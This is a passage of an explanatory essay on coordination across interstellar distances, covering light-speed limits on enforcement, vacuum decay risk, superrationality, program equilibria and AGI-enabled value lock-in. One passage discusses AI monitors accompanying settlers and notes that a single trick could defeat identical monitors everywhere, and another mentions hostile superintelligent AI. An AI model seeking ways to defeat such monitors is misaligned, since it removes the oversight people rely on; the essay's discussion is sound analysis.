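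One argument for convergence is that wealth makes conflict less attractive. Suppose a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds the same amount. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of doubling their income and a 10 percent chance of death is then worth taking only if their income is less than 512 times the level at which life is barely worth living. Richer people have more to lose from dying, but doubling their income adds no more to their wellbeing than it would to a poorer person's. Assadi cautions that this argument depends on human psychology, which could change. The argument also applies mainly to selfish wants. Someone who values every additional happy life equally will want each additional galaxy as much as the first.

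Moral views might converge too. Some disputes that seem to be about values, such as those between socialists and conservatives, may be about which policies work, and better evidence could narrow them. If there are moral facts that people can discover, inquiry might lead everyone towards them. If there aren't, people might still end up with similar values after enough reflection, but they might not if they start from different views or reflect in different ways.

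Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives some hope that people might reach a very good future even if few possible futures are that good. Most ways of shaping metal don't produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. But the engineers agreed on what counted as flying, and people with different values lack that kind of agreement about what makes a future good. None of these arguments shows that values on Earth will converge in time to help with dangers this century, let alone that distant star systems would converge separately.

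Better bargaining would require less change from people, since they could keep their values. Assadi suggests that AI assistants might help leaders foresee the consequences of a failed negotiation. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing anything else, might let a state demonstrate its strength without exposing its secrets. Countries could also put money in escrow that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce the treaty. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi is sceptical, because the code of a system like today's may be nearly as hard to interpret as a brain, and technology may help deceivers as much as honest parties.

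A programming contest in 2015 showed how a shared tool can favour one side. Contestants wrote software to check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead under an imaginary disarmament treaty. The code had to look correct to expert judges but give false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

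## What distance does to a civilisation spread over many stars

A country that suspects a rival of breaking a treaty may be able to send inspectors within days. People on Earth who suspected a colony ten light-years away of the same thing would have evidence that was ten years old, and the colony wouldn't hear their complaint for another ten years. Nobody has settled around another star, so there is no history to consult, but physics sets some firm limits.

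### How far a threat can reach

Suppose Earth and a colony *D* light-years away have exchanged promises with the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and the colony breaks its promise. The news takes *D* years to reach Earth, and Earth's response takes at least *D* years to arrive, so the lag is at least 2*D*. As with arms treaties, the prospect of a response deters cheating only if a payoff at the end of the lag counts for at least half as much as one today. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the colony can be at most about 6.7 light-years away. Only the three stars of Alpha Centauri and Barnard's Star are that close to the Sun.

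Earth's response could travel at the speed of light if the punishment was to stop sending something useful, such as new designs. If Earth had to send ships at half the speed of light, the lag would be 3*D* and the limit would be 4.5 light-years, just beyond the nearest star.

More patient parties can keep promises over much longer distances.

| Discount factor per year | Longest workable lag | Greatest distance |
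|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | 6.7 light-years |
| 0.99 | 69 years | 34 light-years |
| 0.999 | 693 years | 346 light-years |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 years | 3,466 light-years |

Long lives have the same effect. If people value every year of their lives equally and live *T* years on average, with the same chance of dying each year, the limit is about 0.35*T* light-years, or 35 light-years for an average life of a century. For promises to hold across the Milky Way, roughly 100,000 light-years wide, people would have to live nearly 300,000 years on average. The same limit applies to governments. If a government has the half-life of a typical national constitution, about 19 years, and values the future less only because it might not survive, it could keep a promise over at most 9.5 light-years.

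The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that communication delays between nearby stars would be manageable. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he argues that delays of years or decades would be comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people lived much longer than they do now. For someone who lived 1,000 years, waiting 20 years for an answer would be like waiting about a year and a half in an 80-year life. He agrees that delays of thousands of years would be a more serious problem.

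Colonies could also police their neighbours instead of answering to Earth. Stars near the Sun are typically about five light-years apart, so neighbouring colonies in a long chain could be within the limit for a discount factor of 0.95. But each colony would need its own reason to punish its neighbours. If a whole region lost interest in a rule that mainly protected people far away, no colony close enough to object in time would want to object.

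### Colonies that can never answer

Within a galaxy, a reply can always arrive eventually, but between distant galaxies it may never arrive, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today can only ever reach places now within about 16.6 billion light-years.

The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats this distance as a budget, *R*max. He measures distances on a map that expands with the universe, so that galaxies keep roughly the same positions on it. A ship that travels a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of the speed of light uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each later message between the colony and home uses up another *R*. If *Rₙ* is the greatest distance at which they can exchange *n* messages in turn, starting with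 the colony's first report, then

*Rₙ*/*v* + *nRₙ* = *R*max, so *Rₙ* = *vR*max/(1 + *vn*).

Settlers moving outwards forever at speed *v* would get as far as *vR*max. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the final civilisation that can exchange at least *n* messages with home is 1/(1 + *vn*)³.

If settlement spread at half the speed of light, it would end 8.3 billion light-years from home, but only colonies within about 5.5 billion light-years could ever signal back. That region is 1/1.5³, or 30 percent, of the final volume, so colonies in the other 70 percent could never signal home. That share rises to seven-eighths as the speed of settlement approaches that of light.

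| Speed of settlement, as a fraction of light speed | Farthest colony that can signal home (billions of light-years) | Share that can never signal home | Share that can signal home and get a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 25% | 58% |
| 0.26 | 3.4 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 70% | 12.5% |
| Close to 1 | 8.3 | 87.5% | 4% |

The last column matters for enforcement because punishment from home requires one message to report the breach and another to respond. If settlement spreads at half the speed of light, seven-eighths of the civilisation would be permanently beyond home's control. Slower settlement would raise the share of colonies that can signal home, but not the number, because its only effect would be to leave distant places unsettled.

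Olson makes four assumptions: nothing travels faster than light, the standard model of cosmology remains roughly correct, settlement spreads at a constant speed on a map that expands with the universe, and no other civilisation gets in the way. The second may be the least secure. The University of Waterloo's *Largest-ever survey of physicists puts Standard Model of cosmology under scrutiny* reports that the model failed to win majority support in a large international survey. A survey can't settle whether the model is correct, but if the acceleration of the universe's expansion weakened enough, more colonies could stay in touch.

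The limit also doesn't apply within groups of galaxies that gravity holds together. Messages can pass indefinitely between galaxies in our Local Group, which includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, though each message between those two takes about 2.5 million years. The nearest large galaxy outside the group, NGC 300, is about 6 million light-years away. We could exchange roughly 2,770 messages with it before the expansion of the universe made further contact impossible. With the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, we could exchange about 70.

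People on Earth might still want to settle places they will never hear from, much as they want their distant descendants to do well. Even if they didn't want this, Olson points out that expansion could continue as long as each colony had its own reason to settle the next galaxy. The colonies therefore wouldn't need to agree to keep spreading, and expansion would stop only if all of them held back.

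### One trigger for a whole galaxy

A colony beyond the horizon can never send a signal to Earth, so it can't send a weapon either. There is no such protection within the Local Group, where some dangers might spread from a single star system to all the others.

Jordan Stone, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that interstellar travel could eventually destroy a civilisation of any size. He sorts threats by their reach. An asteroid or a nuclear war could ruin one planet, and an exploding star could affect several nearby systems, so humanity could survive either kind of disaster by spreading out. His list of dangers to a whole galaxy includes self-replicating machines built to attack every civilisation they find, hostile superintelligent AI, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert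 ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

Vacuum decay is the hardest of these to defend against. In empty space, the fields that fill the universe may be at a local low point in energy rather than the lowest possible one, like a lake partway up a mountain. If one small region fell to a lower state, a bubble of altered physics would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy all the atoms in its path. Nobody could see the bubble coming, because light from it would arrive at practically the same moment. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that this might happen naturally 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, but still only in an extremely distant future. Stone, however, worries that somebody will cause it.

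He uses the formula for the probability of at least one failure. Suppose a galaxy has a billion settled systems, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of causing a galaxy-wide disaster. The chance of disaster is then 0.1 percent per year, and disaster is almost certain within 10,000 years. Toby Ord, in a comment on the post, applied the same reasoning to 100 billion systems. Keeping their combined risk to 1 percent per century would require each system's risk to be no more than one in ten trillion per century.

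Punishment can't deter a disaster that leaves no survivors, and a distant government couldn't intervene in time. Stone concludes that a system of government able to prevent such disasters must be in place before settlers leave, and that interstellar travel should be banned until then.

### Could anyone set off vacuum decay?

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 105 physicists and got 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6 percent chance that a state with lower energy than our vacuum exists. Six said 50 percent, often to show that they didn't know, while the others mostly gave much higher or much lower figures. Current theory predicts that our vacuum can decay, but this prediction assumes the theory holds at energies far beyond any that physicists have tested.

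The survey's next question was whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay, assuming it is possible. Eleven of the 20 respondents said there was no chance, and five put it at 90 to 100 percent. The paper reports an average of 18.8 percent, which must be a mistake if those counts are right, because the five high answers alone would bring the average to at least 22.5 percent. With either figure, multiplying the answers to the two questions gives roughly a one in ten chance that people could ever trigger vacuum decay. This is only a rough guide to the group's views, because the group was small and hardly anyone gave a middling answer to the second question.

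Four of those who said zero argued that if the decay could be triggered, the heat of the early universe or some violent event since would already have done it. Alessandro Strumia's *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) gives reason to doubt this. He estimates that starting the decay would take about 1,000 Higgs bosons packed into the same tiny region. Their total energy might be only about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram person one metre, but collisions between a few particles almost never produce that arrangement, however energetic they are. The early universe's heat would not have made decay likely either, because heat also strengthens the barrier against it. The absence of a natural trigger is therefore weak evidence about whether engineers could start the decay by deliberately bringing many particles together.

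Triggering vacuum decay would be extraordinarily difficult, however. It might take colliders about a million times more energetic than today's largest, and Strumia calls his own ideas for such colliders wild speculation. He also stresses that better measurements might show that the vacuum is stable. He finds that natural cosmic rays could not have caused the decay, but his results don't settle whether a civilisation with the resources of many stars could.

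Lukas Finnveden noted in the comments that Stone had used a 50 percent estimate for vacuum decay, although the survey's figure near 50 percent was for whether decay is possible in principle. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could do anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden countered with the example of a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physicists can describe how one would behave, but nobody could build it, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. Finnveden is right that a state physics allows may be impossible to reach, and the case for near-certain disaster can't depend on vacuum decay alone.

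### When a small risk becomes a certainty

Even if a galaxy-wide disaster is possible, near-certainty doesn't follow from the mere fact that the risk is above zero. If the risk in century *t* is *r*ₜ, the chance of surviving every century is

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)…

As long as no single century is certain to bring disaster, this product stays above zero if the sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + … is finite, and falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. The table starts with a risk of 1 percent in the first century.

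| Risk in later centuries | Sum of all the risks | Chance of surviving a billion years | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | No limit | Practically zero | Zero |
| 1% divided by *t* | No limit | About 85% | Zero |
| 1% divided by *t*² | 1.6% | 98% | 98% |
| Halves every century | 2% | 98% | 98% |

In the second row, disaster is certain over infinite time, but most civilisations with that pattern of risk would last a billion years. Cutting the risk by a constant fraction each century would be enough for indefinite survival. Ord says in his comment that this is necessary, but the third row shows that a somewhat slower fall also works.

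Expansion makes the condition harder to meet, because the table covers the whole civilisation's risk. If settlers spread in all directions at a steady speed, the number of systems grows roughly with the cube of time, so the risk per system has to fall faster than 1/*t*⁴. Once the galaxy is full, the number stops growing and the condition becomes easier to meet.

Stone also assumes that the systems' risks are independent, which Michael St. Jules questioned in the comments. Whether vacuum decay can be triggered depends on physics, which is the same in every system. If there is a 10 percent chance that it can, then a billion systems trying for a billion years can't raise the chance of that disaster above 10 percent. St. Jules added that a long period without disaster should make people more confident that they are safe. For vacuum decay, such a period is weaker evidence than it seems, because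 only survivors could observe it.

### Governing before settling

Stone sets six requirements for a system of government that could prevent galaxy-wide disasters:

1. It spreads ahead of settlement or along with it.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galaxy-wide disaster or to suffering on an astronomical scale.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
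5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing them.
6. It can detect new alien civilisations and either work with them or become part of their government.

He remarks that the third, fourth and fifth basically describe God. The third may be impossible to confirm, since nobody can be sure a list of dangers is complete. Stone guesses that his own list covers less than half of the dangers. The second would make any mistake in the system permanent. Other commenters worried about tyranny, and Stone concedes that the proposal sounds authoritarian.

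Buck Shlegeris suggested a simpler approach, in which AI monitors travel with the settlers and stop them from doing certain things. This would overcome the light-speed lag, because the monitors would not need instructions from Earth. Another commenter, Jacob Watts, proposed that monitors look only for dangerous devices, alert others if they find one, and delete everything else they see. Stone doubted that help would arrive in time. If he is right, each monitor needs the power to act alone, and settlers have to trust it with that power. Monitors of the same design would probably follow the same rules everywhere without staying in contact, but a trick that defeated one might defeat them all.

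Stone's sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), looks for less drastic options. It argues that a galaxy-wide disaster becomes inevitable only when actors are powerful, divergent and abundant, so changing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger.

To limit power, a civilisation could cap the resources each system may control, so that none could build the most dangerous machines. Several systems might still combine their resources in secret, and somebody would have to enforce the cap. To limit divergence, settlers could send the same AI to every system, or hope that advanced societies come to similar moral conclusions. They could also send updates from a central authority, but then a failure at the centre could affect everyone. To limit abundance, a civilisation could settle few systems, or send only machines to most of them. Ord suggested something similar in his comment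 on the first post. His suggestions included settlements with little technology and virtual worlds whose inhabitants can't affect anything outside.

Limiting abundance looks the most dependable of the three, because an empty star system needs no monitoring and has no inhabitants whose views could change. It would also mean giving up much of what people hope to gain from settling the galaxy. Limiting divergence would allow more settlement, but colonies would have to remain alike for millions of years with only slow contact.

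Some of the listed dangers may also be easier to resist than Stone first thought. Finnveden argued that destroying something far away requires concentrating a great deal of energy on a small target, and that defenders can avoid being hit by moving unpredictably. An attacker ten light-years away sees where the target was ten years ago, and even a beam of light takes another ten years to arrive, so the target has had 20 years to move. Moving works better for space stations than for planets, and it doesn't help against vacuum decay. Stone originally expected attackers to win eventually, but in the sequel he thinks basic physics favours defenders. The probability he gives that galaxy-wide dangers are real and could destroy a civilisation ranges from 20 to 70 percent, depending on the day.

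### Does spreading out make humanity safer?

Before Stone's posts, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that expansion into space would make human extinction more likely. He was worried about settling our own solar system as well as distant stars. A society that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and a Mars colony that no longer needed Earth might become a rival that Earth couldn't control.

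Émile Torres, drawing on Deudney's work, extended the argument to the galaxy in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). Settlers around different stars would gradually diverge, through evolution and by altering their own bodies and minds, until they could hardly understand one another. Even peaceful groups might then arm themselves out of fear, and each would see the others' defences as a threat. On Earth, a government can limit such fears by enforcing the law. But a message to the star Gliese 581 takes about 20 years, so no central government could respond quickly to a war there. Torres also doubts that threats of retaliation would keep the peace, because with billions of possible attackers, a victim might not know who had attacked.

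Ćirković replies that Torres assumes far-future beings will have the aggression that evolution gave humans, although beings who design their own minds may not keep it. He admits that they could still have conflicting goals. He also calculates that a weapon able to scatter the Milky Way's stars would have to convert more than 3,000 Suns' worth of matter into energy, which makes blowing the galaxy apart very implausible. His reply is more convincing about ordinary war than about self-replicating machines, which could draw energy from each star they reached, or vacuum decay, which would release its own energy.

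The main case for dispersal is that a disaster on one planet would leave survivors on others. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction hits Earth about once in 100 million years. Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. If people did nothing to prevent such impacts, the chance of avoiding them all for that long would be about 1 in 22,000. But the chance of an impact in the next century is one in a million, so natural disasters are a good reason to leave Earth eventually, not to hurry. A colony also can't serve as a backup until it can survive without Earth. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites research suggesting that a Mars colony would need at least a century to produce enough food for a million people.

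Ord combined the two sides in a simple model. Each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one in a million chance of destroying civilisation on every planet. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so humanity ends only if every planet fails in the same century or one planet destroys them all.

| Settled planets | Chance per century that humanity ends |
|---|---|
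| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

The risk falls quickly at first because each new planet is another backup. After about six planets, the backups are so unlikely to fail together that another planet adds more danger than safety. This number depends on made-up inputs, but it isn't very sensitive to them. If the chance of a planet destroying everyone were a million times smaller, the safest number would rise only from 6 to 12. A million planets would then have a combined risk of about one in a million per century, so settling far more than 12 would add little risk.

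In the model, planets' local disasters are independent, but neighbouring planets might share a war, a computer virus or a dangerous AI system. The civilisation would then need more planets for the same protection. The planets would also have to be farther apart or less closely connected, which would make it harder for them to monitor one another.

People don't have to choose the final number of settlements now. Another essay in Nautilus, which argues for colonising the galaxy, says later generations will be better able to judge and that keeping civilisation intact is more important today. Even an early launch might not be irreversible. A ship travelling at 5 percent of the speed of light would take 200 years to reach a star ten light-years away. One that left 150 years later at half the speed of light would arrive 30 years before it. Stone thinks such a mission could probably persuade the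 first settlers to join a common system of government, provided they hadn't already sent ships of their own to the next star.

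## Coordinating with no contact at all

Strict far coordination depends on computations giving the same result wherever and whenever they run. A program that adds 2 and 2 gives 4 on Earth, in the Andromeda galaxy and five billion years from now. If decisions also come from computations, two parties that run the same computation on the same inputs will make the same decision without exchanging a message. For example, a colony that will never hear from Earth could still know what Earth would decide if the settlers brought a working copy of whoever makes Earth's decisions.

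DragonGod's post assumes that minds are computations and that engineers will be able to copy them almost perfectly. Nobody can copy a human brain today, and some philosophers doubt that a mind is a computation. Software is easy to copy, but a program with random steps can give different answers each time it runs. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, even copies of one language model sometimes failed to match.

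Getting the same inputs to both sides is just as hard. Suppose Earth and a colony run identical procedures for deciding whether to ban a type of physics experiment, and Earth has a serious accident that the colony never hears about. Earth may then ban the experiment while the colony continues it. To be sure of making the same decision, they must base it only on things both know, such as what they knew before they parted, the date, or an event both can see in the sky.

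### What the colonists could take with them

DragonGod imagines a united civilisation preparing to send a colony ship to a nearby star. Before the ship leaves, the civilisation freezes its system of government and gives the colony a matching one. The most direct method is then to copy the main decision makers and give the copies the same offices in the colony. The copies start with the originals' values and ways of deciding, so they should do what the originals would have done in the same situation.

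Alternatively, the colony can choose its own leaders and carry simulations of Earth's, while Earth keeps simulations of the colony's. Each side can then use its simulations to predict what the other would do. The two sets of leaders no longer have to be alike, but both sides must agree beforehand how much weight to give these predictions.

Suppose a simulation gives the original's answer to a yes-or-no question 70 percent of the time and errs at random otherwise. If we asked it 101 times and took the more common answer, we would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. But repetition doesn't help with a mistake that the simulation makes every time. Errors also add up across a government. If 20 simulated leaders each have a 99 percent chance of answering correctly, the chance that all 20 do is 82 percent.

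A frozen constitution would avoid this dependence on particular people. The civilisation would write down its values and rules so that any official could apply them, and might use AI systems to enforce them. Germany's constitution has unamendable clauses, but a single court interprets them. Two courts that never hear from each other could read the same words differently without finding out.

Leaders can also die or lose power, and then the other side is matching its decisions to someone who no longer makes any. DragonGod proposes backing up leaders often and waking a backup when necessary, or training successors to decide as their predecessors did. A leader restored from a century-old backup might closely match the other side's simulation, but would know nothing about the past hundred years.

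The last method is periodic resynchronisation. Earth and the colony would reconnect, investigate any surprising differences and make new simulations, perhaps every century for a colony at Alpha Centauri and much less often for distant ones. This is probably the most practical method, but it requires contact, so it is far coordination only in the wide sense. If a colony is beyond the distance at which Olson found that no signal can return, Earth could influence it only through what it sent with the settlers or soon after them.

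### Distance or freedom to change

DragonGod concludes that a civilisation can coordinate over unlimited distances only if it freezes the core of how it makes decisions, and that one that wants to remain free to change must keep its colonies close enough to reconnect. Freezing only the leaders' decision-making might not work for long, because citizens whose values kept changing would find their government more and more alien.

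A possible compromise is to spend a long time working out a constitution, freeze it, and let colonies change however they like within its limits. Colonies in the same galaxy or group of galaxies could reconnect, while the groups drifted apart.

The trade-off is a little less strict than DragonGod suggests, because parties can also change in step if they agree on the change beforehand. If both adopt a law that expires after 10,000 years, it expires in both places without a message. But they can't respond together to a discovery or argument that has reached only one of them, and much moral and political change comes from discoveries and arguments.

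Coordination of this kind also makes colonies share their weaknesses. Suppose a hundred colonies each have a 1 percent chance of adopting a policy that destroys the colony adopting it. If they decide independently, they will almost certainly not all die. If they all use the same procedure in the same situation, there is a 1 percent chance that they all die. Sameness helps when any one colony could destroy all the others, because one shared decision gives fewer chances of a fatal failure than a hundred independent ones. DragonGod suggests leaving the solar system only after becoming secure against self-destruction, which is close to Stone's proposal to set up a government before settling the galaxy.

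### Superrationality

Two copies of the same decision maker would solve the rescue crews' problem, since both would pick the same radio channel. But in a prisoner's dilemma, they might both conclude that defecting is the better choice. They would then be coordinated, but each would get 1 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought they should conclude the opposite. For his *Scientific American* column in 1983, he asked twenty friends to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, with that choice applying against each of the other nineteen. He used the standard payoffs in dollars, so everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter argued that if there is one rational answer, every rational player will reach it. Each player is therefore choosing between $57 for everyone and $19 for everyone, and should cooperate.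 He called this superrationality.

Fourteen of the twenty defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Hofstadter had chosen people he considered clever, but they didn't reason alike. His argument may be right for players who know they think the same way, but it is of little use to players who can only hope they do.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can inspect one another, so players who act through them don't have to rely on hope. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Following Tennenholtz, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

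One simple program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back to a 1984 paper by McAfee. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

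Cooperating only with identical code is fragile, since one extra character ends the cooperation. A program could instead simulate the other one and copy its choice. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests counting a program that never stops as a defector.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a way to end the chain. With a small probability, say 5 percent, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, the chain stops after about 20 levels on average. The innermost program cooperates, so the program simulating it cooperates too, and so on up to the original two. Against this program, one that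 always defected would get cooperation only 5 percent of the time and average 1.2, far less than the 3 each program gets when both cooperate.

With three players, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, and their number usually grows without limit. Programs can avoid this by reasoning about each other instead. If two programs each cooperate when they can prove that the other will, then Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both cooperate. According to a discussion of *acausal normalcy* on the Effective Altruism Forum, such proofs avoid the endless recursion and need much less computing than simulations.

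All of this assumes that each player runs the code the other player reads. A colony out of contact would have only the code Earth was using when the ship left. DragonGod also relies on unforgeable digital signatures, which prove who sent a message but not which program the sender now follows.

### One's own choice as evidence

A party that can't read the other's current code may still know that the two of them think alike. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that its own choice is then evidence about the other's. Suppose that, whichever option Earth picks, the colony picks the same one with probability *p*. With the standard payoffs, Earth can expect

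3*p* from cooperating, and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* from defecting.

Cooperating is better if 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, which means that *p* must be above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

Whether Earth should cooperate depends on how much its choice reveals about the colony's, not just on how often the two sides agree. Let *a* be the chance that the colony cooperates if Earth does, and *b* the chance that it cooperates if Earth defects. Cooperating is better if 3*a* > 1 + 4*b*. If Earth already knows what the colony has done, its choice reveals nothing more, so *a* and *b* are equal and the condition can't hold. Oesterheld illustrates this with a postal worker who tells each player in a game like Hofstadter's what the others are going to choose. The players then all have a reason to defect, even if they hear that everyone else is cooperating. News from the other side helps with almost every other coordination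 problem, but it can ruin this kind of cooperation unless the players commit beforehand to ignoring it.

Oesterheld argues that if a player wants everyone to cooperate except himself, a similar player would make the same exception for herself. So a colony that finds a special reason to exempt itself from a shared rule should expect other colonies to find special reasons too.

With more parties, much weaker evidence can be enough to make cooperating worthwhile. In Oesterheld's version of the game, each of twenty players either takes $5 or gives $2 to each of the other nineteen. Cooperating is worthwhile if it makes each of the others at least 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate. With a thousand others, 0.25 points would be enough.

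Oesterheld is mainly interested in strangers in a universe, or a set of universes, large enough to contain many civilisations that think as we do. A civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering might be able to add either 1 unit to its own cause or 100 to what distant civilisations value. If the others face similar choices and reason the same way, every civilisation gains when each helps the others. This resembles moral trade, but nobody negotiates, and each civilisation has to guess what the others want. Oesterheld thinks the conditions for such cooperation are rarely met on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists work on the idea up to 2025 in its *Overview*, but says it doesn't currently treat the idea as a priority.

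### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists judge an action only by what it causes, and Earth's choice can't cause anything in a colony beyond its reach. Whatever the colony does, Earth gets more by defecting. On this view, if Earth cooperates, it gives up that gain for evidence that the colony is probably cooperating too, without causing the colony to cooperate.

Philosophers have argued about this since 1969 using Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent of philosophers would take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 percent would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory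 were especially likely to take both.

Treating choices as evidence can also seem to lead to bad decisions. In an imaginary case that Oesterheld borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum. Chewing protects people, lowering the death rate among those with the gene from 99 to 89 percent. Someone who treated chewing as bad news about their genes might give it up and increase their risk.

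Oesterheld replies that a gene that influences a choice differs from two parties using the same reasoning. He adds that people who decide after studying the figures learn little from their choice about whether they have the gene, because the figures explain that choice. These points defend evidential reasoning against the charge that it leads to absurd results, but a causal theorist can accept them and still ask why a correlation should be a reason to act.

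The dispute matters less for colonies that start from Earth, because before the ship leaves, Earth can still affect what both sides will do later. Oesterheld describes someone who learns that copies of her will play the game tomorrow. Even if she is a causal theorist, she should commit today to cooperating, because her copies will have the same commitment. Similarly, Earth could choose between a procedure that leads both sides to cooperate, with a payoff of 3 each, and one that leads both to defect, with a payoff of 1 each. A causal theorist would choose the cooperative procedure, but it has to be hard to change, because each side would later do better by replacing it. Civilisations with separate origins can't use this solution, so the objection applies to them in full.

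### When drift ends cooperation

A commitment made before departure is useful only while both sides keep it. To illustrate how drift could undermine it, suppose that the two sides are certain to choose alike when they part, and that after *t* years the chance has fallen to

*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*e*^(−*kt*),

where *k* is the rate of drift and *e* is about 2.718. Eventually the two sides agree no more often than two coin tosses would. An agent using its own choice as evidence stops cooperating when *p* falls to 5/7, which happens when *kt* reaches about 0.85. If *k* is 0.1 percent a year, cooperation ends after about 850 years. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how quickly two separated civilisations would diverge, and a different curve would give a different date.

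Under the model, cooperation across the galaxy would be hard to sustain. Settlers crossing the Milky Way at half the speed of light would need about 200,000 years, so they would still cooperate with Earth on arrival only if *k* were no more than about 0.0004 percent a year. Staying in touch wouldn't remove the limit, because Earth's latest information about a colony 1,000 light-years away is always at least 1,000 years old, which is already too old if *k* is 0.1 percent a year.

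High enough stakes, however, can make cooperation the better choice despite drift. If each side lost 100 points from joint defection instead of gaining 1, cooperation would be better whenever *p* was above about 5 percent. Even two sides that had drifted as far apart as the model allows would then have enough reason to cooperate. This would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would prefer to cooperate even if it knew the other was defecting.

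### Could values stay fixed?

No human institution has kept its values unchanged for anywhere close to 200,000 years. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the mental work that people do) could make this possible. People forget, reinterpret and die, but a computer can store a detailed description of values, or a whole digital mind, and copy it exactly. AI systems could then run institutions according to those values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such institutions could become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings would interrupt them.

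Their argument relies partly on error correction. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each item and once a year resets all three to whatever the majority says. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong during the year, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail. The chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298 percent,

or about 0.03 percent. More copies reduce it very quickly.

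| Number of copies | Chance of a wrong majority in a year | In 1,000 years | In a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | over 99.9% | practically certain |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% | practically certain |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | less than one in a trillion | less than one in a billion | less than one in a million |

These figures cover a single item, and a description of values would contain an enormous number of items. But real hardware is far more reliable than this. One estimate for ordinary computer memory is about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits a day. Keeping copies in many places would protect the information against fires and local wars. Random decay therefore doesn't look like a serious obstacle to preserving it.

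Preserving values is harder than preserving information. The majority vote among copies preserves any mistake in the original description, and it spreads an attacker's change if the attacker alters most of the copies. An AI system's values might also be mixed up with everything else it has learned, so that they shift as it learns more, even if every bit is stored correctly. One remedy is to keep the original system in storage and run a copy of it to judge its successors' actions, but the copy would have to understand a world it had never seen.

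Identical values don't guarantee identical decisions either. Two colonies might both preserve a rule to protect people and then have to decide whether digital copies of people count. If the rule leaves this undefined, they could reach opposite answers even if both have kept its exact wording.

### Should anyone try?

Some of DragonGod's readers on LessWrong doubted that the idea made sense. The commenter who preferred the word "control" also asked who the key decision makers were and wanted a formal definition of coordination. The commenter argued that Earth and a colony have no need to trade if they already want the same things everywhere, and can't reach an agreement without communicating if they don't. DragonGod admitted leaving out many details and said the kind of coordination in the post was somewhat limited.

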